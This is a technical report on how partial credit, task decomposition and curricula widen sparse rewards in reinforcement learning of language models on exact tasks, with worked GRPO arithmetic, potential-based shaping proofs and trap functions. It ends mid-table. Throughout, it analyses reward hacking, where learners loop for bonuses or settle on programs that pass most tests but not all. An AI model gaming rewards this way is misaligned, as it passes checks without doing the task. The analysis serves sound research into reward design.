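# Partial credit, decomposition and curricula for tasks with exact solutions, and how they are gamed

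## Why exact tasks give a learner so little to learn from

Some tasks have an exact solution, meaning an output that meets the whole specification, such as a computer program that passes every test or a formal proof that a proof checker accepts. These tasks suit automatic training because a machine can check the answer, but the score gives the learner little information. A program that fails one test in ten gets the same failing score as a page of nonsense. Partial credit, decomposition and curricula are three training methods that give the learner a usable score earlier, but all of them can change what it ends up learning.

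Most recent work on the problem concerns large language models, which write text one small piece (token) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a check scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well.

### The training loop

Many of the experiments on exact tasks use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One training step runs like this:

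1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Together they form a rollout group, often of 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the group. The result is the answer's group-relative advantage.
4. The training program changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

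Everything this report covers depends on the scoring in step 2 and the comparison in step 3. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard ways to score a program. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests the program passes. It is a graded reward, meaning that it gives partial credit to programs that pass only some of the tests. With ten tests, the pass-rate reward can take eleven values, while the binary reward only distinguishes passing all ten from passing fewer.

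The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, usually over the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

If one program in a group of 16 passes every test, the mean binary reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful program gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 pass, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to zero in both cases. The method only compares a model's answers with each other. This also reduces the computation needed, since older methods used a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect.

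The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, because their rewards vary least. A lone success therefore counts for a lot. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group of eight add up to the same total whether one answer is correct or four are. Difficulty therefore changes how often a problem provides a signal, but not the overall size of that signal.

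When every answer in the group has the same score, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that holds for any shared score, so sixteen programs that each pass nine tests out of ten produce no more change than sixteen that pass none. Some training set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model (the KL penalty). When the scores are equal, only this penalty changes the model, and it moves the model towards the reference version regardless of the right answer.

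According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem with no correct samples contributes no gradient (the direction in which training would move the parameters) under GRPO, the older methods REINFORCE and RLOO, or the paper's own method. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because subtracting the mean score cancels the shift.

### How often a group contains a success

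Let *p* be the chance that one sampled answer is exactly right, and *G* the number of answers in the group. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance that the group contains both kinds, and so produces an update, is what remains, in the form that *FADE* (2026) gives it:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

On a hard problem, the samples in a group are almost never all correct, and the group may contain no correct ones. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that all 16 samples in a group fail is 0.999^16, or 98.4%, so about 1.6% of groups contain a success. If the chance is 5%, about 56% do.

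| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average samples until the first success | Samples for a 90% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,000 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100 | about 230 |
| 1 in 20 | 56% | 20 | about 45 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 10 | about 22 |

In the upper rows, the share of useful groups is roughly G times p. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a small rise in the success chance matters a great deal there. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 barely changes a benchmark score, but it multiplies the number of useful groups by about nine. Each useful group can also raise the success chance, which makes later useful groups more frequent.

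*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers in all, and that each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long in the earlier part of the run. If the model had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering each question correctly, about 60% of those steps would have contained no correct answer. Its actual success rate was much higher, averaging 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before training and 77.9% at the end. Checking final answers can therefore be enough for a model that already succeeds occasionally.

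That run also gave an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, so its total reward was not purely binary. A group without a correct answer could still produce an update if some answers had the tags and others did not, but that update would train the model to use the tags and carry no information about how to solve the problem.

An average success rate can also mislead. *I-SDPO* (2026) notes that for a varied set of problems, one has to compute the chance of an all-failed group for each problem and then average those chances, and the result can differ a lot from what the average success rate suggests. Suppose the average success rate is 5%. If the model solves each problem 5% of the time, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If it solves a tenth of the problems 50% of the time and never solves the rest, only about 10% of groups contain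 a success, and all of those come from the problems where the model needed the least help.

Researchers had been using the same arithmetic to evaluate models before they applied it to training. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 hand-written programming problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests. They reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct. For a single problem this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the share of groups of 16 that contain a success is simply the model's pass@16. To estimate it, they drew *n* samples, counted the *c* correct ones and computed

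pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that miss every correct program. With 200 samples, one of them correct, pass@100 comes to 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1 in 200 straight into the simple formula gives 0.39, and that shortcut is too low on average as well.

On three example problems from one easy benchmark, Codex's chances of success per sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A group of 16 samples would contain at least one success about 95% of the time at 0.17 and under 8% of the time at 0.005.

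The chance of success gets this small because an exact solution needs many parts to be right at once, so a model can be fairly competent at every part of a task and still almost never complete it. If a program takes ten separate decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, the whole program is right about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Sampling more and discarding silent groups

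Two remedies change neither the task nor the reward. One is to draw more samples on problems the model rarely solves. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the total number of samples fixed and moved some to these problems from ones the model reliably solves, giving especially hard problems up to 93 each. The share of samples that contributed to an update rose by 20–40%, and scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points on average. This helps in the middle rows of the table, but at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 93 samples still contains no success about nine times out of ten.

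The other remedy is to discard groups whose scores are all equal and keep sampling new problems until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling, and adding it to the rest of the recipe raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. It makes training steadier and stops uninformative groups from diluting the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, hard problems are the most likely to drop out, so training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. That may be a good trade-off for a model that already solves many of its problems, but it doesn't help with problems the model has never solved.

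A designer who has worked solutions could first train the model to imitate them, but a new theorem or an unsolved programming task may not have any.

### Three kinds of widening

The remaining option is to change the training so that the learner gets a signal before it finds its first exact solution. We can call any such change *widening*. A designer can widen a task by changing the reward, the unit being rewarded, or the problems.

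A small problem shows all three. The task is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or "none" if there isn't one. For [4, 9, 9, 2] the answer is 4. There are ten tests: seven ordinary lists, two in which the largest number appears twice, and one in which all the numbers are equal. (Current models solve this at once, so imagine a much weaker learner.) Three wrong programs are worth following:

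- One sorts the list and returns the second entry from the top. It passes the seven ordinary tests and fails the other three.
- One removes repeats first, then sorts and returns the second entry from the top. It crashes when only one distinct value remains, and passes nine tests.
- One always returns "none" and passes a single test.

Under the binary reward all three score zero, and a group made up of them produces no update.

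**Changing the reward** means giving partial credit. With the pass rate as reward, the three programs score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The scores within the group now differ, so the model gets an update from its first attempts.

**Changing the unit** means splitting the task into parts (decomposition) and rewarding each part for passing its own tests. Here the parts are a function that removes repeats, one that sorts, and one that picks the right entry and handles the short list. If a learner gets each part right 20% of the time, the whole comes out right 0.8% of the time. A group of 16 attempts at the whole then contains a success about 12% of the time, compared with about 97% for 16 attempts at one part. For a formal proof, the parts would be lemmas, intermediate statements that the checker can verify separately.

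**Changing the problems** means using a curriculum, an ordering or mix of training problems that includes some the learner can already sometimes solve. The designer might begin with lists that have no repeats and at least two entries, or give the learner a half-finished program to complete. The reward stays binary. For the program with ten coin-flip decisions, supplying the first five correctly raises the chance of success from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 32, and about 40% of groups of 16 then contain a success. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to move the starting point. In its simplified search task, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the size of the task if the distance from every starting point to the goal grows in proportion to that size.

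### Whether the exact solution is best, and whether training gets there

A widened training set-up can fail because the exact solution no longer earns the highest reward, or because training never finds that solution even though it still earns the highest reward. These two failures are easy to confuse.

A binary reward gives 1 to exact solutions and 0 to everything else, so only an exact solution can earn the top reward, at least if the tests cover the whole specification. But training may never produce one. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search task, and its reward stayed at zero until they mixed in easier graphs of a suitable kind.

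The pass rate also ranks the exact program highest, at 1.0 against 0.9 for the next best in the example. But most of the upward push in an update can still go to a wrong program. Suppose a group of 16 contains ten copies of the sort-only program, five that always return "none", and one that removes repeats first. The mean reward is 0.525. Before any division by the standard deviation, each sort-only program has an advantage of +0.175, and the one that removes repeats has +0.375. That program gets the largest individual boost, but the ten sort-only programs together receive 1.75 of the total upward push of 2.125, or 82%. Later updates may or may not correct this as better programs turn up.

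If a designer splits a task into parts, rewards each part and never checks the assembled program, three correct functions joined by a wrong last line earn as much as an exact solution. A curriculum can also give full reward to a program that fails the full task. On lists without repeats, the sort-only program is an exact solution, so it keeps earning full reward for as long as the training set contains only such lists.

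*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mathematically between a reward's accuracy and its variance. The paper studies learned reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, but its definitions apply to any reward. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward ranks correctly. Reward variance is how much the reward differs across the outputs that the model being trained is likely to produce. The paper proves that low variance makes learning slow however accurate the reward is, and that learning from a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than learning from an almost completely inaccurate one.

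The comparison of fast and slow rewards is an existence result, proved for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. The general speed limit is also quite mild. The time needed grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. A binary reward has variance p(1 − p), so going from a success chance of one half to 1 in 1,000 cuts the variance about 250-fold but raises this lower bound only about sixfold. However, the theorem assumes that the training program has the exact gradient, which would take unlimited sampling. Real training has to estimate the gradient from limited samples, which adds the sampling problem shown in the table.

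Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward can separate one model's outputs well but give another model almost nothing to learn from. A designer can often work out from the task and the reward alone whether the exact solution still gets the highest reward. But whether training reaches that solution depends on what the model already tends to write, and finding out usually takes an experiment.

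## When added reward leaves the best solution unchanged

A learner rewarded for progress can earn more by continuing to make progress than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

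Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small numerical version in which the bicycle moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. A move forward and a move back therefore total −2, and the best plan is to ride straight to the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for every forward move changes that total to +1, so with no time limit, shuttling back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. The remedy is to subtract 3 whenever the bicycle moves back, which makes the total −2 again.

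### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in another state. For a model writing a proof, the state is the text so far. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and the best policies have the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, with no discounting at γ = 1.

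The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, after discounting, the learner receives these extra amounts:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N moves, it telescopes to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), so the learner can't earn anything extra by looping or taking a detour. If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every attempt from the same start then loses the same amount, and the learner can't influence where it starts, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

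Klassen's slides go through the proof for single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

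The right-hand side now contains the shaped reward R + F, and Q* − Φ appears on both sides, so Q* − Φ satisfies the defining equation for optimal values in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is equally close to optimal in the original.

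### A proof with five lemmas

Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas and the task gives the binary reward. Let γ = 1, and let the potential be the fraction of lemmas proved, dropping to zero when an attempt ends for any reason.

| | Four lemmas, then stops | Complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping for the lemmas | 4 × 0.2 = +0.8 | 5 × 0.2 = +1.0 |
| Shaping when the attempt ends | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 1 |
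| **Total** | **0** | **1** |
| Total without the final subtraction | 0.8 | 2 |

The final subtraction makes the totals match the binary reward. If it is left out, the failed attempt keeps 0.8. A complete proof still earns more than any other attempt, but the best policy can change when success is uncertain. Suppose the learner has two strategies. The first reliably proves four lemmas and then reaches a dead end. The second produces a complete proof 30% of the time and proves nothing otherwise. Under the binary reward, their expected rewards are 0 and 0.3. If the learner keeps the credit for its lemmas, they are 0.8 and 0.6, so the learner does better with the first strategy, which never completes a proof.

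### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that, besides multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a fixed amount to it, adding a potential difference is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some task in which a learner can exploit it. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but a designer who wants to use one has to know something about that task, such as which loops are possible or how reliably the learner can finish.

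Rewarding each milestone only once is a common precaution, and it prevents the bicycle's circling. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions that language models wrote for other learners, notes that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts rank higher. The four-lemma dead end is an example, since it earns each bonus exactly once. A bonus that recurs at every step is riskier, because the learner can earn more by putting off finishing.

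### Outputs that receive a single score

Language-model training often gives each output a single score as a whole, in which case potential-based shaping has no effect. The shaping terms for an output sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the problem statement, so every reward in a rollout group shifts by the same constant and the advantages don't change. A group of sixteen failed proofs still produces no update, even if some contain four correct lemmas and others contain none.

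A designer who wants to rank failed attempts by a single score has to leave out the final subtraction, and the guarantee no longer holds without it. The pass rate is such a score. If Φ is the fraction of tests that the program passes, the pass rate is the term Φ(s_N) that the final subtraction would have removed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a pass rate given as a reward at the end, although such a reward is still highest for programs that pass every test. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes a related distinction between a term added to the task reward, which the invariance results cover, and a new reward that replaces it, which they don't.

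*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows how easy it is to overlook the final term. It uses a learned model's score for a chain of reasoning as the potential and sets the score of the bare question to zero. It correctly concludes that the shaping terms for a complete answer telescope to that answer's score. But this score is the final potential, and it differs between answers, so the bonus can rank failed attempts and can also change which policy is best. The paper states a policy-invariance theorem, but potential differences alone cannot support it under these conditions. Any protection has to come from how the bonus combines with the reward for a correct answer.

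Shaping can make a difference when the training program assigns credit step by step, but whether it does depends on the method. One common method credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. If *k* lemmas stand proved when the model takes a step, this sum is the binary reward minus k/5, whatever the model does next. Shaping then only shifts the comparison point for that state, which can make the estimates less noisy but does not, on average, change the direction of the update.

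Other methods credit a step with its immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value, so they can register the +0.2 for a first lemma before any attempt has succeeded. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start, but if it keeps stopping after four lemmas, it keeps receiving −0.8 for the last step, which gradually lowers its value estimates for the earlier steps.

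Some recent methods for language-model agents use the differences in potential more directly. *PGPO* (2026), for tasks with many turns, estimates potentials from statistics over a group's attempts and turns the one-step differences into advantages. *TACO* (2026), for agents that use tools, computes a potential by probing the current state and scoring the result with the outcome reward. Because it applies the difference at the group level, under GRPO's normalisation, and only approximates the state's value, *TACO* treats the theorem as a "soundness argument" and claims no guarantee for the whole method. That caution seems right, because a program that raises the probability of each step according to that step's own difference is not maximising the sum to which the theorem applies.

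### Endings, changing potentials and actions

A nonzero potential at the end of an attempt is harmless if every attempt ends in the same state. In Klassen's row, every attempt ends at the goal, so the goal's potential of 9 is the same for all of them. A proof attempt, however, can end in many states. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the general repair to Grześ (2017), who set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever its length or final state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the requirement to attempts that a time limit cuts off. For a language model, that includes answers that hit the token limit. If those answers kept their potential, a model could gain by reaching the limit with four lemmas proved.

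The discount in the shaping term also has to match the discount on the rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two states have potentials 0 and 1. The correct formula gives +0.9 for moving to the higher-potential state and −1 for coming back. The −1 comes a step later, so it counts as −0.9 and the loop adds nothing. The plain difference in potentials gives +1 and then −1, which counts as −0.9, so each loop adds a small net reward. The agent would then have a reason to go in circles, as in the bicycle example.

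The potential may change during training, though sources describe the guarantee of policy invariance differently. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds, and relies on it to keep improving its potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned estimate of an answer's remaining length as a potential. It recommends keeping the estimate fixed because the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential and the policy change together.

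The two positions are easier to reconcile when we look at when each potential is calculated. Devlin and Kudenko's formula gives each potential a time stamp, γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), so the program later subtracts the same potential it added, and the sum still telescopes. If a program instead adds 0.8 under an old estimate and subtracts 0.5 under a new one, the learner keeps 0.3. Even when the potentials are tracked correctly, the theorem concerns which policies are best, while a real learner must adjust to value estimates that change whenever the potential does. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing potentials interact with neural networks, with value estimates based on the learner's own later estimates, or with reuse of stored experience.

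Potentials that depend on the action are harder to handle because they no longer cancel when the learner compares actions. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed how to use such potentials, but the learner has to add the potential back to its value estimates before choosing an action. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any ordinary bonus into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion protects only the first action of an attempt, so later actions can be suboptimal under the original reward. Their alternative reduces the bonus to zero before training ends.

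Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method adds arbitrary bonuses to the reward during the episode and subtracts their total at the last step. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a chosen delay. The bonus must not depend on actions the learner takes later. In small grid worlds, these methods kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

Methods that preserve the best policies did less well on a harder task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a learner rarely finds any reward without a bonus for exploring. None of them, including the one that fades the bonus out, did better than the plain exploration bonus. So a method that guarantees the best policy stays the same can lose the signal that the learner needs.

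The 2025 paper's own method, ADOPS, estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. ADOPS beat the plain bonus. The paper also proves that some added rewards preserve the best policies without taking the potential-based form of the earlier methods. This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' converse because ADOPS relies on information about the particular task. The ideal version of ADOPS uses exact values, but a learner in training only has estimates.

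### How the choice of potential affects speed

The theorem holds for any potential, but the Brown slides point out that a terrible choice slows learning and wastes exploration, even though the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues suggested using V*(s), the expected total reward from a state under optimal play. With this potential, every optimal action gives a reward of exactly zero and every other action gives less, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

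For the binary reward without discounting, V* is the chance that the best possible continuation completes the proof. This can differ a lot from the number of lemmas proved. V* is zero after four lemmas that lead to a dead end, but it might be close to one after a single lemma that opens the right route. Nobody knows V* for a hard problem, since knowing it would largely solve the problem. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates in their experiments. In one, a learner had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential combined the number of subgoals reached with an estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip.

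Even the ideal potential doesn't ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used this potential, V*, on a 25 by 25 grid and changed only the learner's initial value estimates. With initial values of −1 or 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial values of zero, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting 0.01 away from zero removed the instability. If the initial values are too high, the learner has to try every action before it favors the good ones, and if they are too low, it settles on whichever mediocre action it tried first.

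Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This shifts the reward on every step that doesn't end an attempt to match the initial values, without changing which states the potential favours. However, the shift doesn't cancel on the step that ends an attempt, so it may draw the learner towards any ending or away from all of them. They therefore expect the method to help less in short episodes and in tasks where it matters which ending the learner reaches. Proofs and programs are tasks of the second kind.

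The size of the potential matters too. In the five-lemma example, a learner that goes straight from four lemmas to a finished proof earns 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 on the final step. If each lemma adds 0.5 to the potential instead, the learner earns 1 − 2 = −1 on that step. The total is still 1, but a learner that looks only a step or two ahead has a reason to avoid finishing. Discounting can also make the reward for small steps forward negative. By Müller and Kudenko's formula, if γ = 0.99 and the current potential is 0.8, this happens for any improvement smaller than about 0.008.

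These results come mostly from small control problems with explicit value estimates. Bahrpeyma's review concludes that there is much more theory about when a shaped task has the same solution than about when it is easier to solve.

### When one reward can safely stand in for another

A pass rate can differ from the binary reward and still be good enough, as long as raising it never lowers the chance of an exact solution. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy reward can stand in for the true reward in this sense. They call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as a reversal.

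One of their examples is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. The proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair if the designer rewards the robot for only two of the rooms. But if the designer rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy and lower under the true reward. Leaving parts of the task out of the reward is safe only if the omitted parts together don't outweigh any single part the designer kept.

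Their main theorem is much stricter. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it does not change the ranking.

The pass rate and the binary reward can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always writes a program for the second-largest number that passes nine of its ten tests. It scores 0.9 on the pass rate and 0 on the binary reward. A second model, which writes an exact program half the time and a program that passes nothing the other half, scores 0.5 on both, so only the pass rate ranks the first model higher. Skalse and colleagues generalise this comparison to policies that can depend on the history. They argue that if two rewards disagree about where a policy falls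 on the scale from worst to best, one of them will rank it above some mixture of the worst and best policies and the other will rank it below that mixture.

Considering only good policies doesn't rule out hacking. A model that writes the exact program 60% of the time and otherwise writes one that passes nine of the ten tests has an average pass rate of 0.96. A model that writes the exact program 95% of the time and otherwise fails every test has a lower average, 0.95, even though it solves the problem more often. The theorem also covers policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, some useful pairs of rewards are always unhackable. Pass rate and the binary reward are such a pair when each policy is a fixed program for a single problem, because the exact program ranks first under both and the others all get the same binary reward. But with two such problems, passing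 nine tests on each gives a total pass rate of 1.8, while solving one exactly and passing one test on the other gives only 1.1, though the first choice solves neither problem.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, including ones between policies that training would never visit, and a hackable pair may not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the model can learn to write an exact program for every problem, the pass rate is not hackable in this sense, because maximising it means passing every test. The pass rate is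 hackable if the highest rate the model can reach comes from programs that each fail one test, because those programs solve no problems outright, while the reference model solved 5% of them.

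## Why an optimiser can settle for partial success

Training can settle on behaviour that earns a reward of 0.6 even when an exact solution would earn 1. Whether this happens depends largely on where the behaviours that earn partial credit lie relative to the exact solution.

Both layouts occur in the task of finding a list's second-largest distinct value. The program that starts by removing repeats needs only a small edit to become exact. The program that always returns "none" also earns some credit but has almost nothing in common with an exact solution, so improving it means starting again.

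We can call a partial-credit region *surrounding* if small changes lead from it to the exact solution without lowering the reward, and *separate* otherwise. A *proxy basin* is a large separate region with high reward. Small changes to a behaviour inside it keep or reduce its credit, and none leads to an exact solution. Programs that pass some of their tests can lie in either kind of region.

### A shortcut with fewer places to go wrong

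Suppose an exact program needs 20 correct choices and pays 1. Elsewhere there is a shortcut that needs only 5 correct choices and pays 0.6. Each choice goes wrong independently with probability μ, and a single wrong choice reduces the reward to zero. The expected rewards are

exact program: (1 − μ)^20

shortcut: 0.6 × (1 − μ)^5

Now change the layout, so that the 5 choices are part of the exact program. A damaged exact program still earns 0.6 if those 5 are intact, and its expected reward becomes

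0.6 × (1 − μ)^5 + 0.4 × (1 − μ)^20

| Error rate μ | Shortcut | Exact program, separate credit | Exact program, surrounding credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

With separate credit, the shortcut does better than the exact program once the error rate μ exceeds about 3.4%, where (1 − μ)^15 = 0.6. The exponent is 15 because the exact program has 15 more places to go wrong. More generous credit lowers this threshold, so a shortcut worth 0.9 does better at any error rate above 0.7%. A longer exact program also lowers it. With 100 choices instead of 20, a shortcut worth 0.6 does better above about 0.5%.

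With surrounding credit, the exact program earns the shortcut's expected reward plus something extra, so it is the better option at every error rate below 100%. Five correct choices earn 0.6 in both layouts, but the exact program can be the worse option only with separate credit.

Similar arithmetic applies when a learner can choose between a risky full attempt and a safe partial one. Suppose the full attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, while the partial answer reliably earns *c*. The full attempt has the higher expected reward only when *p* > *c*. If *c* is 0.6, the learner does better giving the partial answer until it can solve the full problem more than 60% of the time. Under a binary reward, *c* is zero, so any chance of success makes the full attempt worthwhile. If a failed attempt keeps some credit *f*, the threshold drops to (*c* − *f*)/(1 − *f*),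 which is 20% when *c* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.5.

### Learning as a zone around the target

Being close to a solution can help even when only the exact solution is rewarded. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms that each had a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible wirings gave any benefit. Each connection had its own gene, which could be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or "?" (a switch that the organism set during its life). Organisms tried random switch settings and kept the good wiring if they found it.

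*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials. Half the genes started as "?", and the rest were split evenly between 1 and 0. Organisms that found the good wiring earlier were more likely to become parents.

An organism with even one wrong gene can never find the correct wiring, and at the start only about 3 organisms in 1,000 have no wrong gene. Their chance of finding it within 1,000 trials depends on how many switches remain open: 0.1% with 20, 3% with 15, 62% with 10 and almost 100% with 5. Each additional switch that the genes set correctly therefore raises the chance of success, so evolution can approach the correct wiring gradually. The credit for a partly correct genotype is its chance of reaching the exact solution, much like the ideal potential V* in reward shaping.

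Hinton and Nowlan never saw the same evolutionary search solve the problem without learning. With learning, it needed far fewer than 2^20 organisms, but that count understates the amount of search. The first generation alone makes about a million trials, roughly as many guesses as blind search needs on average. Still, a learning trial takes less work than producing a new organism, and learning also helps the solution survive reproduction. Without learning, a good organism has fewer than one good offspring on average, because mating usually breaks up a complete set of 20 correct genes. Learning raises that average above one because offspring can learn the missing connections.

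The slope flattens near the top. According to Houghton, the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, but the "?" genes then stay at around 45%. A few trials are usually enough to set the last few switches, so selection puts little pressure on fixing them genetically.

Houghton found a similar plateau in his own simulation, which replaced learning with cooperation. Agents worked in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of 20 genes, at least one member had the correct form. The average number of correct genes per agent rose quickly to 16 and then climbed slowly. When the average is 16, groups already succeed 97% of the time, so an agent gains very little from getting the last four right. When Houghton also favoured agents that had all 20 correct genes themselves, the average rose quickly to 20. Rewarding group success can therefore leave a population just short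 of the exact solution, and an extra reward for individuals that reach it can bring the rest of the population there.

### Trap functions

Computer scientists have also built test problems in which partial credit leads away from the solution. *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems* (2015) traces these problems, called deceptive or trap functions, to Ackley in 1987. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* gives an example with four bits. The best string, 1111, scores 4, and 0000 scores 3. Among the other strings, the score rises with every 1 that turns into a 0, so small rewarded steps lead to 0000, which differs from the answer in every position.

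Mathematicians have worked out how much this hinders a very simple search method, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one string of *n* bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and adopts the new string if it scores at least as well. The table compares three ways of scoring a 20-bit string when the target is all ones.

| Scoring rule | Credit for incomplete strings | Average steps for 20 bits |
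|---|---|---|
| OneMax | One point per correct bit | about 130 |
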